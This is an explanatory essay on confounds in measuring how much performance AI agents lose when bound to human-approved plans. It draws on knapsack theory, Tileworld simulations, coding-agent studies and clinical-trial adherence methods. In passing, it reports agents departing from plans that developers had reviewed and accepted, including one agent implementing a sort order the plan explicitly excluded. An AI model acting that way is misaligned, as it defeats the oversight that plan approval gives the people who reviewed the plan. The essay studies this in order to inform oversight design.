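# Confounds in measuring the performance cost of plan adherence

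## What the cost of following a plan is, and what gets mixed into it

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Many agents write a plan before they begin, and some products let a person approve it first. Plan adherence, which some studies call compliance, is the degree to which the agent carries out the plan's steps in order. Adherence can lower performance because an agent that must keep to its plan cannot make full use of what it discovers along the way, so it may fail at tasks it would have completed without that requirement.

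The obvious way to measure how much performance an agent loses when held to an approved plan is to run it once without a plan and once with one, then subtract the scores. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, did roughly this with a single model, GPT-4o-mini, on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark built from working websites. The agent that decided step by step succeeded on 38.41% of the tasks, and the agent that wrote a full plan first succeeded on 36.29%. The difference is about 17 tasks, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

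Even if the two-point gap is real, its cause is unclear. The model wrote its plans after seeing only the first page of the website, and some of them were bad. For a question about walking from MIT to Harvard and then driving to the airport, the plan left out the click that sets the map to walking directions. The model's prompt included the plan at every step, but no software made the model follow it. The gap may therefore come from following plans or from the plans being bad, and steps where the agent departed from its plan may have diluted either effect.

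### Planners, executors and scaffolds

A plan is a description of the steps for a task, fixed before acting and given to an executor. The planner is the person or model that writes the plan, and the executor is the model that takes the actions. One model can do both jobs in turn. Plans differ a lot in detail. Shahnovsky and Dror's plans list single clicks, while *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard plan for coding agents that has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

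The words "fixed before acting" exclude many systems. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes a planner-executor architecture in which the executing models report back and the planner revises the plan until the result is right. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) calls such plans dynamic, and calls a plan static if the planner writes it once and doesn't revise it. An agent that may rewrite its plan whenever something unexpected happens loses very little performance by following it. Performance loss is therefore mainly a concern for static plans, and an approved plan is static unless each revision goes back to the approver.

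The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop of acting and observing. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, say it also determines when the agent has finished. Scaffolds range from about a hundred lines of code that let a model type commands into a terminal to commercial products with a separate planning phase. The scaffold also largely determines strictness, meaning how closely the set-up makes the executor follow the plan. In the loosest set-ups the plan is advice that the executor may ignore, while in the strictest, software blocks any action that is not in the plan. Coding agents mostly use loose set-ups, where the plan is, as Liu and colleagues put it, "only advisory and without enforcement".

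### Why approve a plan at all

Approving a plan lets a person inspect the steps before the agent does anything. Approving each action separately works for short tasks, but Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that when a task takes dozens of actions, the repeated requests cause friction and users sometimes tune them out. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan at the start. The coding agents Codex and Cursor have plan modes too. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the user and agent agree on an editable plan together, partly so that the user can watch the agent less closely afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with software developers, lists such joint planning as one of four forms of oversight they practise. *Architecting Resilient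 LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building planner-executor systems, also allows an automated verifier to check the plan before the executor begins.

All of this assumes that the agent follows the plan, but agents often do so only in part. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers review and accept plans for new features in a bookmark manager, then let agents implement the plans unattended. The agents kept 42 of the 51 traceable commitments that the developers had written into the plans. In one of the nine misses, the agent's code set a list's sort order in a way that the accepted plan had explicitly excluded. Such a miss matters more if nobody looks at the code afterwards, and one developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed barely reviewed finished code because it had already appeared in the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which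 searched 163,487 Reddit posts for failures of delegated work, opens with a user's complaint that their agent strays from the request so often that doing the job by hand would be quicker.

It is natural to respond by binding the agent more tightly. Whether that is wise depends partly on what the binding costs.

### Total cost and its parts

Three success rates are enough to state the main quantities. Let S(none) be the share of tasks that the executor completes with no plan, S(advice, p) the share that it completes when it sees plan p but may ignore it, and S(bound, p) the share that it completes when it must follow p. The executor, the tasks and the budget stay the same throughout. Then:

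- total cost = S(none) − S(bound, p)
- information value = S(advice, p) − S(none)
- adherence cost = S(advice, p) − S(bound, p)

The free-acting baseline is the run we compare the bound run with, and it has no binding plan. For the total cost, it has no plan at all.

If one subtracts the information value from the adherence cost, S(advice, p) cancels out and the total cost remains:

total cost = adherence cost − information value

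The minus sign is needed because binding an agent to a plan does two things at once. It gives the agent information, which usually helps, and it takes away the agent's discretion, which may hurt. Suppose an executor succeeds on 50% of tasks with no plan, on 70% with the plan as advice, and on 50% when bound to it. The total cost is zero, so a raw comparison would suggest that adherence has no performance cost. Yet the plan's information raises success by 20 points, and the binding rule lowers it by 20 points. Someone who could show the agent the plan without enforcing it would want to know the loss from binding, which the total cost doesn't show.

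The adherence cost has parts of its own. A bound executor may do badly because any plan of that kind would have tied its hands, or because this particular plan was a poor one. Let b be the best plan of a given form, that is, the plan with the highest success among all the plans that the planner could have written in that form with what it knew. Then:

- commitment cost = S(advice, b) − S(bound, b)
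- plan shortfall = S(bound, b) − S(bound, p)

The commitment cost is the adherence cost that remains even when the plan is as good as it can be. Added together, the two come to S(advice, b) − S(bound, p). This equals the adherence cost of the approved plan if S(advice, b) = S(advice, p), or in words, if the advised executor does equally well under both plans:

adherence cost = commitment cost + plan shortfall

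The condition is plausible for an executor good enough to ignore a bad plan, but it fails for one that relies on whatever plan it is given.

### A bug in one of two modules

Suppose a program has a bug that is in module A with probability 0.6 and in module B with probability 0.4. Anyone who reads the program's logs can tell which. The planner has to write a single line naming the module to repair before anyone opens the logs.

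If a free executor reads the logs perfectly, it always repairs the right module and succeeds in 100% of cases. The best one-line plan is "repair A", which succeeds in 60%. If the approved plan is instead "repair B", which succeeds in 40%, the total cost is 60 points. This executor can always check the logs, so neither plan would change what it does if given only as advice. The information value is therefore zero, and the adherence cost is also 60 points. Of these, 40 are commitment cost (100 − 60), which no one-line plan could have avoided, and 20 are plan shortfall (60 − 40), which the approver could have avoided by choosing "repair A".

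These figures depend heavily on the executor. The table gives success rates for three executors that differ only in how often they read the logs correctly, and adds a branching plan, "read the logs, then repair the module they name".

| Logs read correctly | No plan | Bound to "repair A" | Bound to "repair B" | Bound to the branching plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
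| 70% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% (chance) | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

An executor that reads the logs correctly 70% of the time does only 10 points better using its own judgement than following the best one-line plan. An executor that reads them at chance does 10 points worse using its own judgement. The two options are equal at 60% accuracy, where the executor's judgement is exactly as good as betting on the likelier module. In general, an ideal reasoner never does worse by staying free to react than by following a fixed plan, but real executors misread evidence, and a sound plan can protect them from their mistakes.

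The executor at chance also shows how splitting the adherence cost into commitment cost and plan shortfall can fail. If the executor follows any advice it gets, it succeeds in 60% of cases when advised to repair A and in 40% when advised to repair B. Binding it to either plan changes nothing, so the adherence cost and commitment cost of "repair B" are both zero. The plan shortfall is still 20 points, so the commitment cost and shortfall no longer add up to the adherence cost. The harm of the bad plan appears instead in the information value, which is now minus 10 points.

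The branching plan removes the commitment cost entirely for the perfect reader. The executor is just as bound as before, but the plan now includes an instruction to use the logs. The commitment cost therefore depends on the form of the plan as well as on adherence. If the planner may write branches, the best available plan gives the perfect reader 100%, and the 60 points lost under "repair B" are all plan shortfall. If the planner may write only unbranched plans, 40 of those 60 points are commitment cost. A reported commitment cost is not fully defined unless the study also states which plans it allowed.

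A plan can also branch on failure, as in "repair A, and if the tests still fail, repair B". This plan always succeeds but wastes a repair in 40% of cases, so the success rate doesn't show the loss. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it compared agents that assumed the hidden facts and planned all the way to the goal with agents that planned only over what they had observed. Both kinds could replan after a rejected action, and they reached similar success rates. But the agents that committed early generally made many more failed attempts, while the cautious agents needed more calls to the model, markedly more where the early committers had informative statistics about a hidden floor plan. If a failed attempt can delete a file or send an email, equal success rates can hide a difference in harm.

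### Five things that move the number

Five confounds can shift the measured cost in the two-module example, and studies of real agents contain all of them.

One confound is plan quality. The perfect reader loses 40 points under "repair A" and 60 under "repair B", although it must follow the same rule in both cases. The problem also occurs in practice, since Liu and colleagues found that coding agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

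The cost can even be negative when the planner is more capable than the executor. If a skilled planner can open the logs before writing the plan, an executor that reads them no better than chance goes from a score of 50% to 100% when it must follow the plan. That gain comes from the planner's reading of the logs, not from adherence. Thangarajah and colleagues found a smaller gain of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, where a small model solved 42.8% of the issues with no plan and 57.8% with a plan from a stronger model.

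The measured cost can take almost any value depending on which tasks are chosen. Following "repair A" doesn't lower the perfect reader's score on a benchmark where every bug is in A, but lowers it by 100 points on one where every bug is in B. Tasks can also be too easy to show a cost. In Felder and colleagues' study, all 32 implementations with a plan and all 16 without one passed every test of the required behaviour, so those tests could not show a difference in either direction.

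Strictness is a confound because an agent bound to a plan may not always follow it. If the perfect reader follows "repair B" only half the time and otherwise trusts the logs, it succeeds in 70% of cases, and the measured performance cost is 30 points instead of 60. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gave agents their own declared plans as text in the prompt. The agents kept to the declared structure in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

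The last confound is the baseline. If the free executor may test its repair and try again while the bound one gets a single attempt, even the executor at chance always succeeds when free. "Repair A" then appears to lower its success rate by 40 points, although it raised the rate by 10 when both had one attempt. The mismatch can also favour the plan. Thangarajah and colleagues allowed up to 500 turns for exploring the code during planning and then 100 turns for the repair, whereas the run without a plan had only the 100. Some of the 15 points that the plan seemed to add may therefore come from the extra time exploring the code.

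## Theory and simulation: what commitment costs when the plan is good

Mathematical models and small simulations avoid most of these confounds. A researcher who specifies every probability in a problem can compute the best plan, so none of the loss comes from a poor plan. The researcher can also give the free agent and the bound agent the same abilities. Any remaining difference in performance between the two agents is commitment cost.

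### Fixed plans and policies

Control theory distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop control. An open-loop plan fixes every action in advance, like a washing machine programme that runs to the end whether or not the clothes are clean. A closed-loop policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the observations so far, like a thermostat's rule of turning on the heating when the room is cold.

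The best closed-loop policy never does worse than the best open-loop plan, because every open-loop plan is also a policy that ignores observations, such as "Repair module A whatever the logs show." The two perform equally well when no observation could improve the choice of the next action.

The argument assumes that observing carries no penalty and that the agent follows the best policy. If both hold, the commitment cost is zero or positive, and its size depends on the problem.

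### The adaptivity gap

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, the study of decisions with uncertain outcomes, measure the size of the loss as a ratio. For a given problem instance I, let ADAPT(I) be the expected value of the best policy and NONADAPT(I) the expected value of the best fixed plan. The adaptivity gap is the largest ratio that any instance can produce:

adaptivity gap = sup over I of ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I)

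A gap of 1 would mean that committing to a plan never loses value, and a gap of 4 would mean that a fixed plan can lose up to three quarters of the achievable value. For an ideal executor, the commitment cost is the difference between the two quantities that the gap compares as a ratio.

The term comes from work on the stochastic knapsack problem. In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) studied packing items of known value and uncertain size one at a time until one doesn't fit. The items can also represent jobs of uncertain length run before a deadline. In one of their small instances, with sizes converted to hours, the deadline is ten hours away and each of three jobs is worth 1 if it finishes in time. Job 1 takes 2 or 6 hours with equal probability, job 2 always takes 8 hours, and job 3 takes 4 or 9 hours with equal probability. Nobody can cancel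 a job once it has started, and the first job to overrun the deadline ends the process.

Suppose the plan fixes the order as 1, 2, 3. Job 1 always finishes. Job 2 finishes only if job 1 took 2 hours, so the plan completes 1.5 jobs on average, and no other fixed order does better. A scheduler who can check the clock also starts with job 1. If 8 hours remain afterwards, the scheduler runs job 2, which is certain to finish. If only 4 hours remain, the scheduler runs job 3, which has an even chance of finishing. This scheduler completes 1.75 jobs on average, so commitment lowers the average by a quarter of a job, and the ratio of the adaptive average to the fixed one is 7/6.

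Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio for this problem is at most 4 for any jobs and distributions. They also found instances where it comes arbitrarily close to 1.25. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, have since found instances with a ratio of about 1.37. In the worst case, the best fixed order therefore loses between about 27% and 75% of what the best policy would earn.

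The loss can be larger when an overrun wipes out all the value collected so far, as when a drone's battery dies before it can bring its samples home. Barak and Talgam-Cohen mainly study this risky version of the problem and show that its gap is at least 2 and at most 8.47. They also find that one look at the remaining capacity can raise the expected value by up to 69% over the best fixed plan. On some instances, though, a fully adaptive policy still does about 18% better than the best policy with one look.

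None of these constants carries over to AI agents, because they are worst cases for one family of problems and the gap can be much larger in others. If the bug in the two-module example could be in any of n modules with equal probability, the best one-line plan would succeed one time in n, while an agent that read the logs perfectly would always succeed. The ratio of their success rates would be n, which has no upper limit.

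### Plans with a few conditions

Because fixed plans can lose so much, the approver could approve a whole policy instead, but the best policy may be enormous. Dean and colleagues give an example with two types of item in which a decision tree for the best policy needs at least 184,756 end points for 20 items. The same policy also fits in one sentence: while both types are available, pack type A when the remaining capacity is odd and type B when it is even. Whether a person can review a flexible plan therefore depends a great deal on the language the planner is allowed to write it in.

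*Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that short plans with a few well-chosen conditions can recover much of the loss when jobs cost money to run. Suppose a job pays 100 if it finishes and costs 90 whether or not it does, and half the time too few hours remain to finish it. A plan that always runs the job gains 10 half the time and loses 90 the other half, for an average loss of 40. An agent that checks the clock first, and runs the job only when there is time to finish it, gains 5 on average.

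With such costs, no constant bounds the adaptivity gap, which grows in proportion to the largest ratio of cost to expected profit among the jobs. Barak and colleagues then looked for the least flexibility that would restore a constant bound. Letting the agent stop early isn't enough. But if the agent follows a fixed list and skips any job when the remaining time is below that job's threshold, the best such list always earns at least a constant fraction of what the best policy earns.

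A person could read and approve a list of jobs with thresholds before any work begins. Like the branching plan in the two-module example, such a list would avoid much of the commitment cost while still binding the agent to every line. However, the thresholds only help with uncertainties that the planner foresaw. Both knapsack models assume that the planner knows the probability of every possible running time. If a coding agent discovers an undocumented dependency halfway through a task, its plan probably has no condition for it.

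### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

The basic knapsack problem also leaves out the time an agent spends reconsidering its plan, during which the world may change. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to study this trade-off. In Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear while it works. Pollack and Ringuette used it to evaluate a strategy under which an agent normally ignores options that conflict with its current plan. They also discuss the alternative of building every decision into the agent beforehand, so that it never needs to reason while acting, but leave open whether that is feasible in complex settings.

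Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents with different degrees of commitment, from bold agents, which carry out their whole plan before reconsidering, to cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that an agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, what information was available to it and how reliable its actions were.

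Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), repeated the comparison in a simplified Tileworld, where the agent only has to reach a hole to score. The grid was 20 squares wide, and they ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. They varied the world's dynamism (how fast it changes relative to the agent's actions) from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan between 0, 1, 2 and 4 time steps. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

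They also added an adaptive agent that decides when to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated, and keeps walking if its target is closer than the result. If the average distance is 10 steps and the estimate is two new holes, the agent keeps walking towards a target 4 steps away but reconsiders one that is 6 steps away.

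When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, and the cautious agent took the lead once dynamism, the number of world steps per agent action, passed about 28. This crossover makes sense because holes lasted between 240 and 960 world steps. At a dynamism of 28, that is roughly 9 to 34 agent actions, about as long as a walk across the grid, so a bold agent would often arrive too late. The adaptive agent did better than both at every speed.

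Increasing the time needed to plan hurt the cautious agent most. When making a plan took four steps, an agent that replanned before every move spent four fifths of its time planning. The bold and adaptive agents were then about equally effective, although the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. The adaptive agent's commitment to its plans fell as planning time rose, although one might expect the opposite. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more changes happen while the agent is planning, so the new plan goes out of date sooner.

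The bold agent's lead in slow worlds with free planning seems to conflict with the argument about policies, which implies that an agent that can reconsider for free should never lose to one that can't. The most likely explanation is that the cautious agent reconsidered badly, because whenever these agents deliberated, they chose the nearest hole, which isn't always the best choice for the total score. The cautious agent did this before every step. If that explanation is right, the bold agent did better because commitment kept it from making some poor decisions.

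These simulations isolate commitment better than a comparison between two AI products could, because the agents shared the same world and planning method. But a bold agent in Tileworld commits only until it reaches its next hole, then replans with a full view of the grid. An approved plan usually covers the whole task, and the planner may have seen very little of what lies ahead. The bold agent's results therefore probably understate how much commitment hurts performance when surprises are common.

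### Why the cost can be negative

AI executors violate both assumptions behind the guarantee that flexibility never hurts. Schut and Wooldridge note in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that classical decision theory seems to imply that an agent has unlimited time and computation to reach a decision. They describe an alternative standard, from the statistician I. J. Good, that weighs the time and computation used in deliberating against the benefit of a better choice. Sticking to a plan is often rational by that standard.

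In the three-job example, even short reviews can make the flexible scheduler do worse than the fixed order. Suppose the scheduler spends half an hour on a review after each job. If job 1 takes 2 hours, only 7.5 hours remain, which is too little for job 2, so the scheduler tries job 3 and has an even chance of finishing it. If job 1 takes 6 hours, 3.5 hours remain and no other job can finish. The flexible scheduler now completes 1.25 jobs on average, while the fixed order without reviews still completes 1.5. The example exaggerates the effect because its jobs fit the deadline exactly.

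An ideal scheduler would skip the reviews and keep to the fixed order. Many AI agents cannot do this because their scaffold calls the model again after every action, and each call takes time and money. Barak and Talgam-Cohen mention this case, writing that repeated follow-up questions and checks of an AI agent's output can quickly become expensive, even though each one often adds little.

Observations can also mislead an executor. A language model may read an irrelevant error message as proof that a sound approach has failed, or follow a stale comment in the code. The guarantee covers only the best available policy, so it doesn't apply to such an executor or to the one that read the logs no better than chance.

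One can write the two effects as a sum. Let A be the value of the best policy when observation is free, F the value of the best fixed plan, and E the value that a particular executor achieves when it sees that plan but may depart from it. If the executor carries out a binding plan without mistakes, then:

commitment cost = E − F = (A − F) − (A − E)

The first bracket is the value of ideal flexibility, which is never negative. The second is what this executor loses through misreadings, poor choices and time spent reconsidering. The commitment cost is negative whenever the second bracket is larger. In the three-job example with compulsory reviews, the brackets are 0.25 and 0.5, so the commitment cost is −0.25 jobs.

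A measured cost near zero could therefore come from a task with few surprises, where even a perfect executor would gain nothing from flexibility, or from a task full of useful surprises that the executor handles badly. In the second case, the cost should grow as executors improve, because the second bracket shrinks while the first stays the same. A rule that doesn't reduce performance with today's model could reduce it with a better one, even with the same plan and tasks.

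## Correlations between adherence and success

Nobody can compute the best plan for a typical software bug, because nobody knows how likely each possible cause is. Evidence about real agents therefore has to come from their runs. The easiest method is to score how closely existing runs followed their plans and check whether the more adherent runs succeeded more often. But nobody assigned the agents to follow their plans or depart from them, so anything that made an agent depart, such as a hard task or a broken tool, may also have affected whether it succeeded.

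### Scoring a coding agent's run

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold in which a model repairs real software issues. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most runs were on 497 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They left out the other three because no model solved them under any plan. Each model worked under eight settings: the standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), no plan, and six variations that drop, add or reorder phases or repeat the plan every five steps.

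A program assigns each of the agent's actions to a phase. Reading a file counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the repository's existing tests belongs to none of the four phases, so it counts as an extra.

Let P be the set of phases in the plan and R the set of phases that occur in the run. The compliance score then has three components:

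- coverage = |P ∩ R| / |P|, the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once
- order = L / |P|, where L is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order
- fidelity = |P| / |P ∪ R|, which falls below 1 if the run contains phases outside the plan

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent read files for three steps, edited the code in the fourth and submitted a patch that didn't fix the issue. It carried out two of the plan's four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Both phases came in the right order, so its order score is also 2/4, or 0.5. The run contained nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. Its compliance is therefore (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

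The score penalises omissions more than additions because a missing phase lowers both coverage and order. An agent that skips one phase scores 0.83, while one that completes all four phases and also runs the existing tests scores 0.93. The score is also very coarse, since an agent that navigates, writes a test, patches the wrong file and runs the test again scores a perfect 1.

### Mixed results across four models

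For each model under the standard plan, Liu and colleagues tested whether compliance tended to be higher in runs that resolved the issue or in runs that did not.

| Model | Runs with higher compliance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Resolved | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Resolved | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Resolved | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | Unresolved | 0.285 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if compliance and success were unrelated. Only the Devstral-small result is very unlikely to be chance. The DeepSeek-R1 result is weaker than it looks, because with four tests there is a fair chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck.

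A difference with a small p-value can also be small. When Liu and colleagues repeated the same plan to the agent every five steps, Devstral-small's average compliance was 0.92 in resolved runs and 0.91 in unresolved ones. The gap was 0.02 for both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini, but in opposite directions. Only DeepSeek-R1 had a large gap, 0.71 versus 0.42.

These associations don't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that following the plan helps all the agents resolve more issues. The researchers attribute GPT-5 mini's reversed sign to the difficulty of the issues. The model tends to skip reproduction and go straight to the patch on easy issues, where the description often contains enough information to find the bug. It follows the plan more closely on harder issues, which it is more likely to fail.

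### When difficulty affects both

If that explanation is right, a raw comparison could make adherence look harmful even when it helps. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It adheres to its plan on 20 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones, with these results:

| Tasks | Adherent runs | Successes | Non-adherent runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
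| Hard | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

In the pooled figures, adherence looks 28 points worse, yet it makes no difference on the easy tasks and adds 10 points on the hard ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because four fifths of the adherent runs were on hard tasks. If nothing else differs between the runs, comparing them within each level of difficulty and averaging the two differences corrects for this and gives a gain of 5 points.

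Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a reversal of this kind for run length rather than adherence. They examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. When they compared different agents' runs on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. This was true of 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

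Comparing runs on the same task removes the effect of difficulty but adds another confound, because the successful and failed runs come from different agents. A stronger model may both take more steps and succeed more often. Adherence could easily be confounded in the same way. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later and spent more of their steps on validation solved more tasks. This may not be evidence that following the standard plan helps, because each agent had much the same habits on simple and complex tasks, and better models may simply have these habits. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

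Adjusting for difficulty also requires a good way to measure it. Mehtiyev and Assunção identified 12 tasks that needed only a small patch to one file and that human annotators expected to take less than an hour. None of the 19 agents solved any of them. A study that sorted tasks by the annotators' labels would put these 12 in the wrong group.

The bias can also make adherence look better than it is. On 31 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that average compliance was 13% lower than on SWE-bench Verified. The two DeepSeek models spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching without reaching validation. If hard tasks lower both adherence and success, adherence will look helpful even if it has no effect.

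One could remove both confounds by comparing several runs of the same model on the same task. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, and the outcome varied between runs on 96 of the 497 issues for GPT-5 mini and on 210 for DeepSeek-R1. On those issues, one could check whether the successful runs followed the plan more closely. Something during the run, such as a confusing error message, could still have caused both the departure from the plan and the failure.

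### Runs that break down early

In some runs, the failure itself lowers the adherence score. Suppose a run crashes while the agent is still navigating. It has completed one of the four phases, so its compliance is about 0.40, even if the agent had followed the plan perfectly until then.

Under some of the edited plans, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the format the scaffold required, and the run ended after repeated errors. Liu and colleagues report malformed calls on 349 issues when they removed the reproduction phase and on 413 when they added a final summary of the changes. With the summary added, the model's unresolved runs covered an average of 30% of the plan's five phases, compared with 57% in its resolved runs. In many of the unresolved runs, the malformed calls probably caused both the failure and the low coverage, so the difference is not good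 evidence that the runs failed because the model neglected the plan.

These counts are for edited plans, so it is less certain that breakdowns explain the association under the standard plan. The results with reminders suggest that they do, however. DeepSeek-R1's unresolved runs averaged 0.42 compliance, close to the 0.40 of a run that ends during navigation.

Leaving out the crashed runs isn't safe, because the plan may have contributed to the crashes. It is better to score only the beginning of each run. Mehtiyev and Assunção did something similar when they measured how much of an agent's first ten steps was spent editing. A breakdown at step 30 can't affect a score based on the first ten steps, although an early misunderstanding of the task still could.

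### Errors in measuring adherence

Liu and colleagues' broad phases are easy to recognise. Their program and two human annotators classified 320 actions and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The sample consisted of the first action of each phase, which may be easier to classify than the average action.

It is much harder to judge whether an agent kept to a plan made up of specific steps. Oota and colleagues, whose agents wrote such plans, used a program that counts a plan as kept only if it can match every step to one of the agent's actions in the declared order. The program ignores steps that involve no action and allows extra actions in between. On 100 runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it agreed with two human annotators at kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. But the annotators agreed with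 each other at only 0.35, giving the same verdict on 71% of the runs. The program therefore did about as well as a person, and much of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. In one run, the agent planned to carry a pillow to the sofa and then fetch a second one, but it tried to pick up both before delivering the first, which some people would call a departure from the plan and others wouldn't.

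Random labelling errors shrink the measured effect. If both annotators are wrong equally often and independently, 71% agreement implies that each is wrong about 18% of the time. Suppose half of all runs adhere, and adherence lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%. With 18% of the labels wrong, runs labelled adherent succeed about 44% of the time and the others about 56%, so a true loss of 20 points would appear as about 13.

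If the errors depend on the outcome, they can also create an apparent effect where there is none. A judge who knows that a task went well may be more likely to credit the agent with steps it skipped. Oota and colleagues used a language model as an additional judge of adherence, and instructed it not to count a step as completed just because the task succeeded, to try to prevent this.

Adherence also tends to fall as plans get longer. An executor that carries out each step with probability 0.9 will complete every step of a four-step plan 66% of the time, but only 35% of the time for a ten-step plan. Oota and colleagues found an even steeper decline in ALFWorld, where agents with the plan in their prompt followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven. If harder tasks tend to need longer plans, they will have lower adherence scores for this reason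 alone.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because many patients in drug trials don't take their pills as prescribed. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, including patients who never took a pill. A per-protocol analysis is meant to estimate what the effect of the assigned treatment would have been if everyone had adhered to it. The simplest version leaves out the patients who didn't adhere.

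The Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack, shows how misleading comparisons based on adherence can be. According to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, five-year mortality was similar among men assigned to the drug clofibrate (18.2%) and men assigned to a placebo (19.4%). Within the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their pills died, against 24.6% of the others, which made the drug look effective for those who took it. But the same comparison in the placebo group, published in 1980, showed an even larger gap, with 15.1% against 28.2%. The placebo is unlikely to have prevented those deaths, so the men who took their pills must have differed from the others in some other way. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial made little difference to the gap.

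Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, argue that adjustment can work with better methods and data from the whole trial. A man whose heart disease gets worse may stop taking his pills and then die, and no characteristic recorded at the start would reveal this. They therefore also used data from check-ups every four months. They gave more weight to patients whose adherence was unusual given their medical history up to that point, which makes the adherent and non-adherent groups more alike. In a 2016 reanalysis, this approach and some other changes had reduced the mortality gap from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. The 2018 estimates range from −0.7 to 4.5 points, but even the narrowest confidence interval runs from about −3 to 9 points, so a sizeable gap could remain.

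An agent whose run is going wrong is in a similar position to the man whose heart disease gets worse. To apply intention-to-treat analysis to agents, researchers would decide in advance which runs must follow the plan, then count every run under its assigned condition, even if the agent crashed or departed from the plan. They have an advantage over medical researchers because they can run the same task under both conditions.

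Comparing success rates between runs where the plan is binding and runs where it is advice gives the effect of imposing the rule, which is what someone choosing a product setting needs to know. However, it understates the effect of adherence itself if the executor often breaks the rule or would often have followed the plan anyway. Suppose 50% of runs adhere when the plan is advice and 90% when it is binding, and the rule lowers the success rate by 8 points. If the rule makes no run less adherent and affects only the runs whose adherence it changes, the whole loss comes from 40% of the runs, and adherence lowers success in those runs by 8 / 0.4 = 20 points. With agents, the rule may also affect other runs, since a blocked action uses up a turn even in a run that would have returned to the plan by itself.

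Leaving out the runs that broke the rule is riskier. In *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects*, Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023) point out that this is valid if departures happen completely at random within each group. But a capable agent is most likely to depart from a plan when it discovers the plan is wrong. In the two-module example, suppose the perfect log reader is told to follow "repair A" but breaks the rule whenever the logs point to module B. Every run that keeps to the plan succeeds, so dropping the other runs makes the plan appear to have no effect on the success rate, even though strict enforcement would have lowered it by 40 points.

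Adjusting for what happened during the run may be easier for agents than for patients, because the logs record everything the agent observed before it departed from the plan. But the weighting method only works if agents with similar histories sometimes adhere and sometimes don't. If a model always abandons its plan after a certain error, there are no adherent runs with that error to use for comparison.

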